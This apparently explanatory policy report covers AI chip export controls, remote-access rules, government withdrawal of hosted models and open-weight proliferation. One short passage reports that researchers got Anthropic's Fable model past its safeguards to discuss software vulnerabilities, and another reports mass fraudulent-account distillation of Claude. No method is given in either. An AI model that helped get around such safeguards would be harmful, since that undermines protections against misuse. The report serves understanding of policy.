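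Demand provides a weak check on how much compute Chinese companies rent. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimated from these companies' needs that they use about 2.8 million H100-equivalents. If they own 1.9 million, they rent about 900,000, which falls between the two other figures. But the author says the method involves a lot of guesswork, and if demand were 20% below the estimate, the rented amount would drop to about 340,000.

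Even so, China was probably getting at least as much computing from legal rental as from smuggling, and with less trouble. Rented chips come with power, cooling and repairs, which the buyer of a smuggled server has to arrange. Licences for the H200 reportedly limit each Chinese buyer to 75,000 chips, whereas renters had no limit and could use newer models.

### The rule of November 2026

The new rule closes part of the gap by using the existing controls on chips, without treating the rental of a chip as an export. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that anyone who exports an advanced chip, or passes it on abroad, now needs a licence if they know it will go into a data centre that provides "significant" computing to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China, Macau or another country under an American arms embargo.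 The requirement applies wherever the chip is going.

"Significant" means a combined total processing performance (TPP) of more than 12 million. Rhodium Group's *Silent Saboteurs* (2025) equates 790 million TPP with roughly 50,000 H100s, or about 15,800 TPP each. The threshold is therefore about 760 H100s, or about 333 B200s at 36,000 TPP each. KIberblick's *GLM-5.5 und Kimi K4 kommen wohl später* (2026) gives similar figures of 750 H100s and 330 B200s. INF Tech's Indonesian cluster was about seven times the threshold, and Tencent's deal was 45 times the threshold.

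An operator can't get under the threshold by spreading a customer's computing over several of its own buildings, because the rule counts "linked data centres" together. These are sites that share resources, balance work and copy data to each other. The rule also covers a change of use. If chips are imported to serve local banks and the data centre later rents them to a Chinese developer, it needs a licence at that point, even if somebody else imported the chips.

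Data centres that were already over the threshold have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence. After that they may not continue the service without one, and those that do will "face future export restrictions". The threat mostly concerns future chip shipments, because the United States cannot switch off chips that are already running in Johor. It is still serious for a business that has to keep buying newer chips to stay competitive. Morrison Foerster considers some of BIS's statements about the legality of earlier rentals contestable, so some operators may challenge them.

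The rule also requires a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, whoever the customer is. BIS says that these countries have a higher than normal risk of diversion. Companies with American headquarters are exempt from this part of the rule if they file monthly reports (Stan, 2026, *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*). A Malaysian cloud company therefore has to wait for a licence to import chips that Microsoft can bring into Malaysia without one. Both companies need a licence to rent large numbers of these chips to Chinese customers.

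### What fits under the threshold

A limit of 760 H100s is tiny compared with Abilene, but a Chinese company could still train a good model abroad with that many chips. The Chinese company DeepSeek reported that the full training of its V3 model, which surprised many people with its quality in December 2024, took 2.79 million chip-hours on H800s. The H800 calculates as fast as the H100, so 760 H100s could do the same amount of training in about five months. That estimate excludes the experiments that come before a training run, and the best models of 2026 need far more computing than V3 did. The limit is therefore a bigger obstacle to training a leading model than a good one.

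By the same arithmetic, INF Tech's 2,300 chips have the computing power of about 5,200 H100s, enough to repeat V3's training in a little over three weeks. They would be far too few for the largest models, and Tan reports that sceptics consider them orders of magnitude too few to train any new frontier model.

A Chinese company might also rent 700 H100s from each of twenty unrelated operators. As Morrison Foerster describes it, the rule counts linked sites together, but it doesn't obviously count together everything one customer rents around the world. Training a model this way would be slow, because the chips have to exchange results constantly and the links between distant sites can't keep up. Serving users is much easier to split up, since each question can go to any site with a copy of the model. So the rule probably restricts training more than everyday use.

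Two further gaps are deliberate or at least well known. First, the rule exempts recommendation systems, the software that picks the next video or product for a user, when online shops and social media companies use them. ByteDance could need a great many chips for that purpose alone. Second, a Chinese company that rents chips in Texas seems to be outside the new licence requirement, because sending a chip from one American company to another inside the United States isn't an export. Tan warned in May that closing only the foreign route would push Chinese customers towards renting in the United States. The Remote Access Security Act, which the House of Representatives had passed by then, would cover both routes by defining remote access as an export.

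### Slower models, according to insiders

Early reports suggest that the rule matters to Chinese developers. People familiar with Moonshot, which makes the Kimi models, told Reuters that the company usually puts out a major release every six months and expects that gap to grow to 12 months or more if it loses all overseas computing (*US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*, The Business Times, 2026). KIberblick, citing The Information, reports that Nvidia chips abroad were decisive for the development of Kimi K3 and that K4 might not appear until mid-2027.

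This forecast comes from anonymous insiders and concerns a complete cutoff, which hasn't happened. The rule had been in force for a week, existing data centres had until February, and BIS can grant licences. Moonshot could also rent below the threshold or move work to Chinese chips, although those are scarce.

The case of another developer, Z.ai, shows how hard it will be to separate the rule's effect from other causes. Z.ai had planned to release its GLM-5.5 model in November, but the release slipped to the end of the year before the rule could have had much effect. One source blamed part of that delay on American companies' growing success in blocking distillation, in which a developer trains a model on the answers of a better one. The new restrictions might now push the release into 2027. Meanwhile, Z.ai has released a much smaller model, GLM-5.4, and says that a new design lets it match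 models three or four times its size. If so, better methods can make up for some of the lost computing.

### Who is the customer?

Restrictions on cloud computing work only if the data centre's operator knows who it is serving. The rule directs operators to do "robust due diligence" on their customers, including indirect ownership, according to CyberScoop's *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (2026). According to Tan, a Chinese company can evade these checks by renting through a shell company whose real owner is hard to find, hiding its location with a VPN, or spreading its work over several clusters. Intermediaries are already common. The Business Times cites a New York Times report that a company called Speedmatrix operated Nvidia chips for Alibaba at a data centre in Johor, Malaysia.

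The threshold makes these checks more manageable because operators don't need to investigate small customers, such as a student who rents one chip for an afternoon. At November's price of about $7.19 an hour for a B300, renting 330 chips costs almost $21 million a year, and many Southeast Asian contracts run for five to seven years. It is reasonable to expect an operator to find out who is behind a customer of that size. Operators will still miss some, but a shell company that spends $20 million a year on computing also needs a bank, a contract and a believable reason for wanting it.

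The exemption for recommendation systems is a harder problem, because the operator has to know what ByteDance is using the chips for, such as ranking videos or training a language model, as well as who the customer is. Cloud companies generally say they don't look at what their customers run, though Tan notes that they are technically able to. An operator that wants ByteDance's money and has promised not to look is in a poor position to notice if ByteDance stops using the chips for recommendations and starts using them for something else.

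BIS struggles to check even the hardware it already regulates, and it didn't write the new rule. BIS (2026) attributes the text to the Treasury Department and the National Security Council. A fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations told Stan they had never seen such an arrangement. The best reply to doubts about enforcement is that data centres are large, fixed and few compared with crates of smuggled chips, and their owners will want to buy from Nvidia again. Under the rule, countries that tolerate evasion also risk import restrictions and new licence requirements, so Malaysia has a reason to help.

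### Who pays for the restriction

Data centres in Southeast Asia will bear much of the cost at first. The Business Times reports that some Asian operators are already asking American companies whether they want the capacity that Chinese customers may have to give up. The price of renting a B300 fell by 7% after the end of October, to $7.19. The rule may have contributed, although rental prices also fall for other reasons, such as new supply.

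Operators outside the United States also have to pay for the customer checks and wait for licences. Tan reports a worry that some will find American chips too much trouble and buy Chinese ones instead. They can't yet do so in large numbers, because Chinese companies don't have enough AI chips to export.

Part of the case for restricting rentals is consistency. BIS says the rule brings remote access into line with the controls on physical shipments, and CNAS's *Closing the Remote Access Loop* (2026) argued in June that American cloud infrastructure could be the "missing puzzle piece" for a China short of computing. It is hard to defend a rule that stops a company from buying a chip but lets it rent ten thousand of the same model. However, consistency doesn't answer one of the better arguments for leaving the gap open, which was that the United States could surprise China with a cutoff only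 once and should be able to hold it in reserve in case Chinese AI became more threatening. The rule has now removed that option.

The other argument was that American agencies might be able to watch Chinese companies on American clouds under the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act. If the rule drives Chinese developers to Huawei's chips at home, the United States will have denied them some computing and lost sight of how they use the rest. How much it could see before is secret, but it was probably less than the argument implies, because many of the known rentals were from Asian companies that American surveillance orders don't easily reach.

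## Can a state stop an AI model from spreading?

If a model runs only on its developer's servers, a government with power over the developer can get it switched off within hours. The United States did this in June 2026 to Anthropic's two most advanced models. No customer anywhere could use either one for two weeks, and the one meant for the general public stayed off for almost three. Once a developer has published a model's weights, though, nobody can take them back, and a government can only make the model harder to find or run.

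People who use a hosted model send every question to servers run by the developer or a cloud partner, so a state can act on the developer, the app store, the network or the customer. Once a user has downloaded a model with open weights, they can run it without the developer or the network.

### Italy acts against ChatGPT and DeepSeek

At the end of March 2023 Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' personal data. It objected that OpenAI had no legal basis for collecting the data to train its models and didn't check users' ages. OpenAI blocked visitors from Italy itself, presumably because fines under EU data protection law can reach 4% of a company's worldwide turnover, so internet providers didn't have to block anything. ChatGPT came back on 28 April, after OpenAI had added an age check, a fuller privacy notice and a form for objecting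 to the use of personal data in training.

The economists David Kreitmeir and Paul Raschky looked for indirect signs of how the ban affected use. They first compared the hourly output of more than 8,000 programmers in Italy and other European countries on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. Italian output fell by about half in the first two working days and then recovered, while Italians' use of tools for getting around blocks rose. This could mean that many programmers lost ChatGPT for a couple of days and then regained access. When they repeated the work with over 36,000 programmers, less experienced programmers briefly produced more code without ChatGPT, and only experienced ones did worse, on routine tasks. The evidence that people got around the ban is therefore stronger than the evidence on how it affected their work.

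The Garante had less success with the Chinese company DeepSeek. On 28 January 2025 it asked DeepSeek what it did with Italians' data. The app disappeared from Apple's and Google's Italian stores the next day, but DeepSeek replied that it didn't operate in Italy and that EU law didn't apply to it. On 30 January the Garante ordered it to stop processing Italians' data. People who already had the app could still use it, and the website kept working. Later that year Italy's competition authority opened a case about how clearly DeepSeek warned Italian users that its answers could be false, which suggests Italians could still reach it. Nobody seems to have measured how far Italian use fell.

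OpenAI wanted to keep doing business in Europe, so it obeyed an order it could probably have ignored for a while. DeepSeek had much less to lose. Removing an app from a store stops new users more than existing ones, as South Korea also found when DeepSeek suspended downloads there from February to April 2025.

### China and the American companies both close the door

People in China can't normally use ChatGPT, for two separate reasons. The national firewall blocks it, and OpenAI doesn't offer it there.

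Under rules that took effect in August 2023, a company that offers a chatbot to the Chinese public must pass a security assessment and register its algorithm. The rules also let the internet regulator have foreign services blocked if they don't comply. Just before the rules took effect, Apple removed more than 100 chatbot apps from its Chinese store.

American developers have tightened their own bans since then. In July 2024 OpenAI began blocking Chinese software developers who had been connecting their programs to its models. In September 2025 Anthropic stopped serving any company more than half owned by Chinese companies, wherever it operates. A location-based ban relies on where a connection appears to come from, which a VPN can disguise. Anthropic's ownership rule also covers a Chinese company's subsidiary in Singapore, but enforcing it requires finding out who owns the subsidiary.

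People get around these bans. Honglin Bao, Mengyi Sun and Misha Teplitskiy trained a program to recognize wording that early versions of ChatGPT favoured, such as "delve", and ran it on the abstracts of scientific preprints. By August 2023, about one preprint in eight showed signs of ChatGPT. The share was higher in countries where OpenAI didn't offer ChatGPT, including China and Russia, than in countries where it did. Good Chinese chatbots weren't yet widely available. The result shows that a regional ban may hardly affect a skilled group that wants the service. It doesn't show that the general public used ChatGPT as much, because scientists are unusually skilled at getting around blocks, and those who write in a foreign language have an unusually strong reason to.

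In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million answers from its Claude models for distillation. That is an average of fewer than 700 answers per account, so each account may have looked no busier than an ordinary customer's.

Access to ChatGPT in Iran depends on both the government and OpenAI, and one can allow it while the other doesn't. After the January 2026 blackout, the government let people reach only approved foreign services, and traffic recovered to about a quarter of its earlier level. Aceto and colleagues list ChatGPT among the approved services, along with Gmail, GitHub and the PlayStation network. Instagram, Telegram and YouTube stayed blocked. The authorities may have worried less about a chatbot than about apps that protesters can use to reach each other.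 But OpenAI doesn't offer ChatGPT in Iran, so it could still refuse users whom the government let through. The government's approved-services policy lasted only until the next blackout, on 28 February.

### The United States withdraws a model

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 for general use and Claude Mythos 5 for a small group of trusted organizations that work on cyber defence. Both use the same underlying model, but Mythos has fewer safeguards. Amazon researchers then found a way to get Fable to identify software vulnerabilities that its safeguards should have stopped it from discussing, and the government learned of the method.

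Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick at 5:21 p.m. Washington time on Friday, 12 June. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the letter ordered the company to cut off every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including its foreign employees. The company had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it switched off two models for everyone. ABC News' *Anthropic says it has taken its latest AI models offline* (2026) reported the shutdown soon after midnight, less than seven hours after the letter arrived.

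The order reached further and worked faster than any of the internet shutdowns. One letter to one company stopped all authorized use of the models worldwide in an evening, and users could not get around it with a VPN because the service itself was off. But the order was very poorly targeted. It was aimed at foreigners, yet Americans lost access too because Anthropic did not know its customers' nationalities.

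The government and Anthropic disagree about whether the danger justified the order. Lawrence (2026) reported in *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* that a senior official blamed the company's "recklessness" in dealing with the vulnerabilities. Anthropic replied in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that much weaker models, including Kimi K2.7 from the Chinese company Moonshot, could find the same vulnerabilities. Anthropic had an interest in playing the problem down, but if its tests were right, the order removed a product from the market while other models still had the ability that worried the government.

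Anthropic trained a new filter that blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time, though it also blocks more harmless programming requests. On 26 June the government let a set of American organizations use Mythos again. It lifted the controls on Fable on 30 June, and both models were available again on 1 July.

### Is answering a question an export?

Commerce used a power it normally applies to goods. An "is informed" letter privately tells one company that it now needs a licence for a particular kind of export. *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*, a former government lawyer's account in Just Security, notes that Commerce has often sent such letters to companies that sell chips and chipmaking equipment to China. It had never before sent one that covered every foreigner.

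After Bloomberg published Lutnick's letter, Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* examined the order's legal basis. Lutnick cited a regulation about military intelligence users in certain countries, such as Russia and China, although the order covered people from all countries. He also cited a law that allows interim controls on emerging technology.

It is less clear what Anthropic was supposed to have exported, since its weights stayed where they were. American law treats some transfers inside the country as exports. For example, an engineer who shows secret designs to a foreign colleague in Texas has made a "deemed export" to the colleague's home country. But this requires a "release" of technology or source code, and a Fable user sends a question and gets an answer without seeing the weights or the code. BIS wrote in 2016 that potential access to technology alone isn't a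 release, which fits its older view that renting out computing power isn't an export.

Commerce could answer that a foreign company can copy much of a model's ability through distillation, so giving it access amounts to a slow transfer. A close comparison in Harvard Law Review weakens this argument. Skilled programmers can often work backwards from a finished program to something like its source code, yet the rules don't count giving a foreigner the finished program as a deemed export.

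On 23 June a legal technology company sued over the order, and the government lifted it a week later. Until then, the order's doubtful legal basis made no practical difference, because Anthropic had obeyed it the evening it was issued, though it publicly disagreed. A company that depends on the government's goodwill will rarely risk a penalty to test whether an order is lawful.

The US government also asked OpenAI to limit its GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners, according to *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026). The administration has since set up a "voluntary" framework for new models, which *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) calls a licensing system in practice. The framework was still unpublished in October, so outsiders couldn't tell which models it covered.

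The EU has a clearer legal power but hasn't publicly used it. Since 2 August 2026, the AI Act has allowed the European Commission to order a developer to restrict a general-purpose model's availability in the EU, withdraw it or recall it. Developers that refuse can be fined up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission has to give the developer a hearing before imposing a fine, so a disputed case would probably take far longer than an evening. An order would apply only in the EU, and the developer could comply by blocking visitors from the EU, as OpenAI did with visitors from Italy.

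### A trillion numbers on one disk

These orders would do little about a copy of the weights on somebody else's computer. If the developer of an open-weight model with one trillion parameters (the numbers that make up its weights) stores each parameter in one byte, the model takes up about one terabyte and fits on a single disk.

At 100 megabits a second, a trillion-byte file takes about 22 hours to download. A government that controls the international gateway could notice or interrupt the download. But one person who gets the file can copy it for everyone else, and someone could bypass the gateway by carrying the file into the country on a disk. Even during Iran's second blackout of 2026, when a gigabyte cost up to about $16 on the black market, the download would have cost up to about $16,000, which a business or university could afford.

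Running the model is harder than getting it. To answer quickly, a computer has to keep all the weights in fast memory next to its processors. Nvidia's H200 has 141 gigabytes of such memory, so holding about 1,000 gigabytes of weights takes eight H200s, which leaves about 128 gigabytes for the conversations in progress. Many models of this size use only a fraction of their parameters for each word, but this reduces the calculation and not the memory needed, because the next word may use different parameters.

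A state that can't stop people from having the model file may still be able to use hardware as a physical chokepoint, limiting how many of them can run the model and how many users each can serve.

Hardware controls work much better against a company that wants to serve a hundred million people than against someone who wants to run a single copy, which takes only eight chips. Smugglers in China commonly sell chips by the dozen. Four of the newer B300s are enough, because each has 288 gigabytes of memory, and renting four costs about $29 an hour at November's price of $7.19 each. The American limit on renting chips to Chinese companies abroad starts at about 760 H100s. An H200 calculates at the same speed, so a Chinese company could stay just under the limit by renting 94 servers with eight H200s each from one operator, and run a separate copy on each server.

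Smaller models are even easier to spread. Developers can also compress a model by storing each parameter in 4 bits instead of 8, which usually reduces its quality slightly.

| Parameters | Bits per parameter | File size | Download at 100 megabits a second | Hardware needed to hold the weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 trillion | 8 | 1,000 GB | 22 hours | Eight H200s |
| 1 trillion | 4 | 500 GB | 11 hours | Four H200s |
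| 27 billion | 8 | 27 GB | 36 minutes | One H200, or a laptop with a lot of memory |
| 27 billion | 4 | 13.5 GB | 18 minutes | A good laptop |

The smaller model in the table is the same size as Alibaba's Qwen 3.8, a 27-billion-parameter model that the programmer Simon Willison was running on his laptop in November 2026 (Willison (2026)). Export controls on data centre chips don't affect a machine like that. A 27-billion-parameter model can't do everything that a trillion-parameter one can, so hardware still matters for the most demanding uses. But if a state fears something a small model can already do, controlling advanced chips won't prevent it.

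### Controls on the weights themselves

The United States briefly had a rule restricting exports of AI model weights. The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 created a category on the export control list, ECCN 4E091, for the weights of closed models trained with at least 10^26 operations. Sending such weights to most countries would have required a licence, and the rule would also have covered some weights produced abroad with American chips.

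The category left out open weights entirely. Reddie (2026) points out in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* that nobody can practically contain a model's distribution after publication. The category also left out any closed model weaker than the best open one, since a buyer who couldn't get the closed model could download something better. Every improvement in open models would therefore have shrunk the list of closed models that needed protecting.

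BIS abandoned the Diffusion Rule before companies had to comply with most of it, and the November 2026 rule on remote access to chips formally removed category 4E091, according to Morrison Foerster. The category was therefore never really tested. It would have helped most against a developer that wanted to install its best model in a foreign data centre, because someone has to copy the weights there first.

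China has been moving in the other direction. On 16 October 2026 its commerce and science ministries proposed adding 40 technologies, 23 of them in AI, to the list of technologies that companies may not export or may export only with permission. The draft would ban exports of the core technology of large models trained on sensitive national data, and of AI agents that serve national defence, core government work or critical networks, according to *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026), a report in the state-run Global Times. Yicai Global's *China Proposes Export Controls on 40 AI, Biomedicine, and Solar Techs* (2026) reported that the commerce ministry described the revision as routine and not aimed at any country.

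AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) describes two large exceptions to China's proposed AI export controls. Foreigners could still use Chinese models over the internet without an export licence, and technology already public through open-source releases or scientific papers would be exempt. New open-source exports would get a simpler licensing procedure.

Suppose Moonshot builds its next model with a technique on the restricted list. Under the draft, the company could serve users in Brazil from servers in China without a licence, but it would need one to install the model in a Brazilian data centre. It would presumably also need one to publish the weights for the first time, unless the technique was already public. The American order in June did nearly the reverse, cutting off people's access to a model whose weights were not being moved.

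*China Drafts Controls on 23 AI Technologies, Separates Service Access* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that the draft isn't final, but that some transfers have needed advance registration since the day it came out. If China does restrict open weights, it will have to act before a developer publishes them, because a release can't be undone. The exemption for public technology reflects this. In late July, *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models* (Uren, 2026) reported that Beijing was considering limits on open weights. Three days later, Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3, its strongest model.

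### Has anyone recalled a released model?

No government or company seems to have successfully recalled an open-weight model. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) treats the inability to recall a model as a basic property of open weights, and the known attempts support this view.

In February 2023 Meta gave the weights of its first LLaMA model only to researchers it had approved. About a week later somebody posted a download link on the message board 4chan. Meta asked websites to remove their copies, but the model kept circulating, and people built new models from it.

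A year later Microsoft researchers published WizardLM-2 and took it down within about a day, because they had forgotten a required test for toxic output. Users had already downloaded it and soon put copies back online. This recall had about as good a chance of working as any could, because the developer acted voluntarily and the model had been public for only hours.

Removing the official copy can still reduce casual use, since most people won't search for an unofficial one or trust it if they find it. Blocking a download site does less when others have a reason to copy the site. Since 2023, China has blocked Hugging Face, the American site where most developers publish their weights, but Chinese programmers use mirrors of it or ModelScope, a similar site that Alibaba runs.

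### Acting on hosts and government buyers

Most businesses that use a large open-weight model pay a hosting company to run it rather than owning eight H200 GPUs themselves. A government can give orders to hosting companies. *Open-Weight Diplomacy* (Sharma, 2026) reports that the Trump administration was considering an order to make American companies liable for hosting Chinese models. Moonshot already uses the same chokepoint commercially. Its licence for Kimi K3 requires large hosting companies to negotiate a separate agreement with the company.

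Stopping individual Americans from downloading weights would be legally difficult. Sharma thinks a true download ban might be unlawful, and Thorlin (2026), in *The Supreme Court’s Open-Weight AI Regulation Gauntlet*, argues that Supreme Court rulings leave the federal government little room to regulate open weights. So far Congress has restricted Chinese models only where the government is the customer. For example, the annual defence bill of December 2025 gave the Pentagon 30 days to remove DeepSeek's models from its systems.

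A rule against hosting would affect far more people, because it would cut off the many American businesses that rent access to Kimi K3. It would be less effective against a company that owns a suitable server or is willing to use a host abroad, and a model small enough for a laptop can run without a host.

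## What do these controls set off in other countries?

China has several times responded to American restrictions within days by limiting exports of metals that factories in Japan and Europe also need. Countries that fear a cutoff have started building their own cables, clouds and data centres, but this takes years, and most of them still depend heavily on the foreign systems they set out to replace. The controls also harm countries they weren't aimed at, because those countries share cables and data centres with the target.

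### A quarter of the world's data in one channel

Damage to a submarine cable affects every country whose traffic uses it, just as Pakistan's 2008 order against YouTube affected people far outside Pakistan. In *Digital Chokepoints*, Porcellacchia, Trebesch and Wache (2026) estimated what such damage would cost. They collected records of 1,773 cable systems laid since 1850 and built a model of the 2023 network.

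In the model, companies produce more when they can draw on data from many places, and slow connections waste their workers' time. Network operators send data along the fastest route, but routes slow down as they fill. A link at full capacity is 24% slower than an empty one, and a link carrying twice its capacity takes about twice as long. When a cable fails, its traffic takes longer routes and delays the data already using them. The model calculates the new delays and converts them into lost income.

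| Passage | Cables | Share of world data traffic |
|---|---|---|
| English Channel and nearby waters | 44 | 25.0% |
| US East Coast, New York to Virginia | 32 | 20.4% |
| Strait of Malacca and Singapore | 29 | 9.7% |
| Central Mediterranean | 32 | 8.1% |
| Mediterranean approach to Suez | 13 | 7.7% |
| Around Taiwan | 17 | 6.7% |
| Red Sea | 17 | 6.5% |

The shares overlap because data can cross several of these passages on one trip. They measure the traffic a cut would interrupt at first, much of which operators could reroute. In the model, losing any single cable has almost no effect worldwide. The effect of losing every cable in a small area is largest in the Strait of Malacca, between the Red Sea and Suez, and east of Newfoundland. The seas around China carry a lot of traffic but matter less, because their cables are spread out and can replace each other.

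The income figures depend heavily on an estimate by Porcellacchia and colleagues that a country's output rises by 0.5% when its use of data rises by 1%. The standard method, based on what countries spend on telecoms, would give about 0.01% and make the losses roughly fifty times smaller. They argue, fairly, that spending leaves out the time people lose waiting for data. But their estimate implies that a country loses about 1% of its income if it gets a tenth of its data over routes that become 30% slower, which seems like a lot for a delay many users would barely notice. The ranking of the passages is more reliable because it hardly depends on this estimate.

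For a complete cutoff, the model may instead understate the harm. In the model, cutting all 14 of Taiwan's international cables causes a loss of more than 2.2, apparently in percent of income, which is modest for an island that would be almost entirely offline. The model assumes that companies can partly replace foreign data with domestic data, and it leaves out failed payments and panic. Satellites would hardly help. Taiwan doesn't have Starlink, and even if it did, the satellites overhead could carry well under 1% of what its cables can.

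### Two breaks in the Red Sea

In February 2024 Houthi forces in Yemen hit a ship in the Red Sea. The ship drifted for two weeks before sinking, and its dragging anchor damaged three cables. According to *Disjoint in Name Only* (2026), all three failed on the same morning. Mauldin's *Navigating Hostile Waters* (2026) reports that the repairs took six months because of further attacks and permit delays.

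Four more cables broke in September 2025, probably because of another anchor. Madory (2025) traced the effects in *Subsea Cables Parted in Red Sea Again*. Shortly after 22:30 UTC on 5 September, the two companies that dominate the market in the United Arab Emirates (UAE) each lost two of their foreign transit providers, and their traffic moved to the remaining ones. Part of Yemen's main network fell back on satellite. Connections between Amazon's data centres in Mumbai and Frankfurt were slower for days. According to Windows Central's *Microsoft links Red Sea cable cuts to global internet slowdown* (2025), Microsoft rerouted its cloud traffic around the Red Sea, but performance still suffered in India, Pakistan and the UAE.

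Total traffic in the affected countries barely changed, because several large cables on the same route still worked. One of them, the Chinese-owned PEACE cable, broke near Sudan six weeks later, and traffic at the Pakistani provider Cybernet fell to about half its usual level, according to Cloudflare. So a break that has little effect on worldwide traffic can still severely disrupt a provider without enough spare capacity on other cables.

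Repairs were again slow. Three of the September cables took five months to fix, and the fourth was still out of service in March 2026.

### Drones hit the cloud

In the 2026 war with Iran, the confirmed damage was to data centres. Bloomberg's *Drone Strikes Damage Amazon Data Centers in the UAE and Bahrain* (2026) reports that in early March Iranian drones directly struck two Amazon sites in the UAE, and that a strike near a third, in Bahrain, damaged its infrastructure. Reuters called it the first known case of military action disrupting a big American technology company's data centre.

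Amazon divides each cloud region into separate zones that can back each other up. Christian (2026), in *War in the Middle East, Damaged Data Centers, and Cloud Disruptions*, reports that the Iranian drone strikes knocked out two of the three zones in the UAE at once, so the backup failed. Three large banks and the ride-hailing and delivery app Careem had outages. Amazon told customers to move their work to other regions, but some banks, hospitals and government agencies couldn't, because local law required them to keep their data in the country. That requirement put the data within reach of the local police, but it also left the data exposed to the drones.

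Six months later, Amazon said it could not recover data that customers had stored only in one of the UAE zones. *AWS ‘Unable To Restore’ Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes* (Haranas, 2026) reports that Amazon's Bahrain region was still effectively offline, though most customers had restarted elsewhere from backups or copies.

Cochrane (2026), in *Dallo stretto di Hormuz dipende anche internet*, wrote in late May that no cables had been damaged in the Strait of Hormuz. In October Iranian security officials told Reuters that they had detailed plans to attack cables in the Gulf if the war resumed, and to prevent repairs. *Iran has detailed plans to hit Gulf undersea cables if war resumes* (The Straits Times, 2026) quotes an estimate that less than 1% of the world's international bandwidth passes through the strait. The danger is mostly to the Gulf states. Bahrain, Kuwait and Qatar also have land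 connections, but these may not be able to carry all their traffic. An analyst quoted in the same report thinks the threats are meant to make Gulf governments and American companies put pressure on President Trump.

### China answers with metals

China's main way to retaliate is to restrict exports of metals that manufacturers elsewhere need. It produces nearly all the world's gallium, which is used in some chips, and refines about 90% of the world's rare earths, a group of metals used in the magnets of electric motors. Since 2023 it has restricted exports of these and other materials soon after American or allied measures.

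| American or allied measure | Chinese measure | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| 30 June 2023: the Netherlands limits exports of chipmaking machines | 3 July 2023: licences for gallium and germanium | 3 days |
| 17 October 2023: US tightens its chip rules | 20 October 2023: licences for graphite | 3 days |
| 2 December 2024: US restricts high-bandwidth memory | 3 December 2024: ban on gallium, germanium and antimony for the US | 1 day |
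| 2 April 2025: US announces worldwide tariffs | 4 April 2025: licences for seven rare earths | 2 days |
| 29 September 2025: US extends its trade blacklist to subsidiaries | 9 October 2025: much wider rare earth controls | 10 days |

The timing makes retaliation likely in most of these cases, but China rarely admitted it. Its commerce ministry usually said that the controls protected national security and weren't aimed at any country. The December 2024 ban was the clearest exception, since it named the United States. In April 2025 the trigger was tariffs, not chip controls. The October 2025 rules were too detailed to have been written in ten days, so officials had presumably prepared them earlier and were waiting for an occasion to issue them.

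The April 2025 licences hurt companies in several countries. Ford closed a car factory in Chicago for a week because it lacked magnets, and Suzuki stopped making its Swift model in Japan, even though Japan had no say in the American tariffs.

The October rules also copied the idea behind the American foreign direct product rule. China claimed authority over foreign goods in which Chinese rare earths made up as little as 0.1% of the value. Before this part took effect, Trump and President Xi Jinping met in South Korea, and each side suspended its latest measure for a year, though China kept the April controls.

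Retaliation may also have reopened some chip sales. In July 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said that letting Nvidia sell its H20 chip to China again was part of a deal to obtain Chinese magnets. If he was right, China used its chokepoint on magnets to loosen American chip controls. But Nvidia had also been lobbying hard for the change, so the magnets may not have been decisive.

### Telling companies not to buy Nvidia

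Much of China's pressure on companies to avoid Nvidia came after the United States had relaxed a control, so it doesn't fit the same pattern. Two weeks after the US government said H20 sales could resume, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain alleged security risks in the chip. The regulator cited American lawmakers' calls for location tracking, the idea behind the Chip Security Act. Nvidia denied that its chips had back doors.

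In September 2025 the Financial Times reported that the regulator had told big technology companies to stop testing and ordering the RTX Pro 6000D, another Nvidia chip made for China. In November Reuters reported that new state-funded data centres could no longer use foreign AI chips.

China's official explanation was security, and a chip that reports its location to an American company would worry most governments. Press reports also blamed Lutnick's televised remark that the United States wanted to get Chinese developers "addicted" to American technology. Beijing may also have wanted to guarantee customers for Huawei and other Chinese chip designers. All three explanations could be true, and the public evidence doesn't show how much each mattered. China was now restricting the same trade from the buyer's side, and some Chinese developers could no longer get chips that Washington was willing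 to let them have.

### Germany's cable of 1900

Governments were building networks to bypass communications chokepoints long before the internet. In 1899, during the Boer War, Britain banned coded and foreign-language telegrams to southern Africa, which also cut France and Germany off from their own colonies. That November the German government asked parliament for money to build a cable network, and a direct cable from Emden to New York opened in 1900. France and the United States also expanded their networks, often along routes that Britain already dominated.

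Porcellacchia and colleagues looked for the same pattern among twelve major cable-owning powers since 1850. When military threats around the world rose by one standard deviation, countries on good terms with the dominant power built about 47% more cable, and countries on bad terms built about 122% more. They adjusted for factors such as traffic and existing cables, but the result is still a correlation. A government that wants an empire may both make more threats and lay more cable.

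Germany's new cables also failed it in wartime. Britain cut most of Germany's direct overseas links in 1914, so German telegrams had to travel over lines where the British could read them.

### Brazil goes around the United States

EllaLink, the direct cable to Europe that Brazil sped up after the Snowden disclosures, opened in June 2021 between Fortaleza and Sines in Portugal. It gave Brazil a second route to Europe but did not make the country independent of the United States. While EllaLink was still being planned, in 2017 and 2018, companies opened three new cables between Brazil and the United States: Monet, Seabras-1 and BRUSA. These made commercial sense because most of what Brazilians wanted online was in the United States or belonged to American companies. In the 2023 model, Central and South America would still lose more than any other region if the United States barred countries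 from using cables that American companies own or share. About 70% of the world's data crosses at least one such cable.
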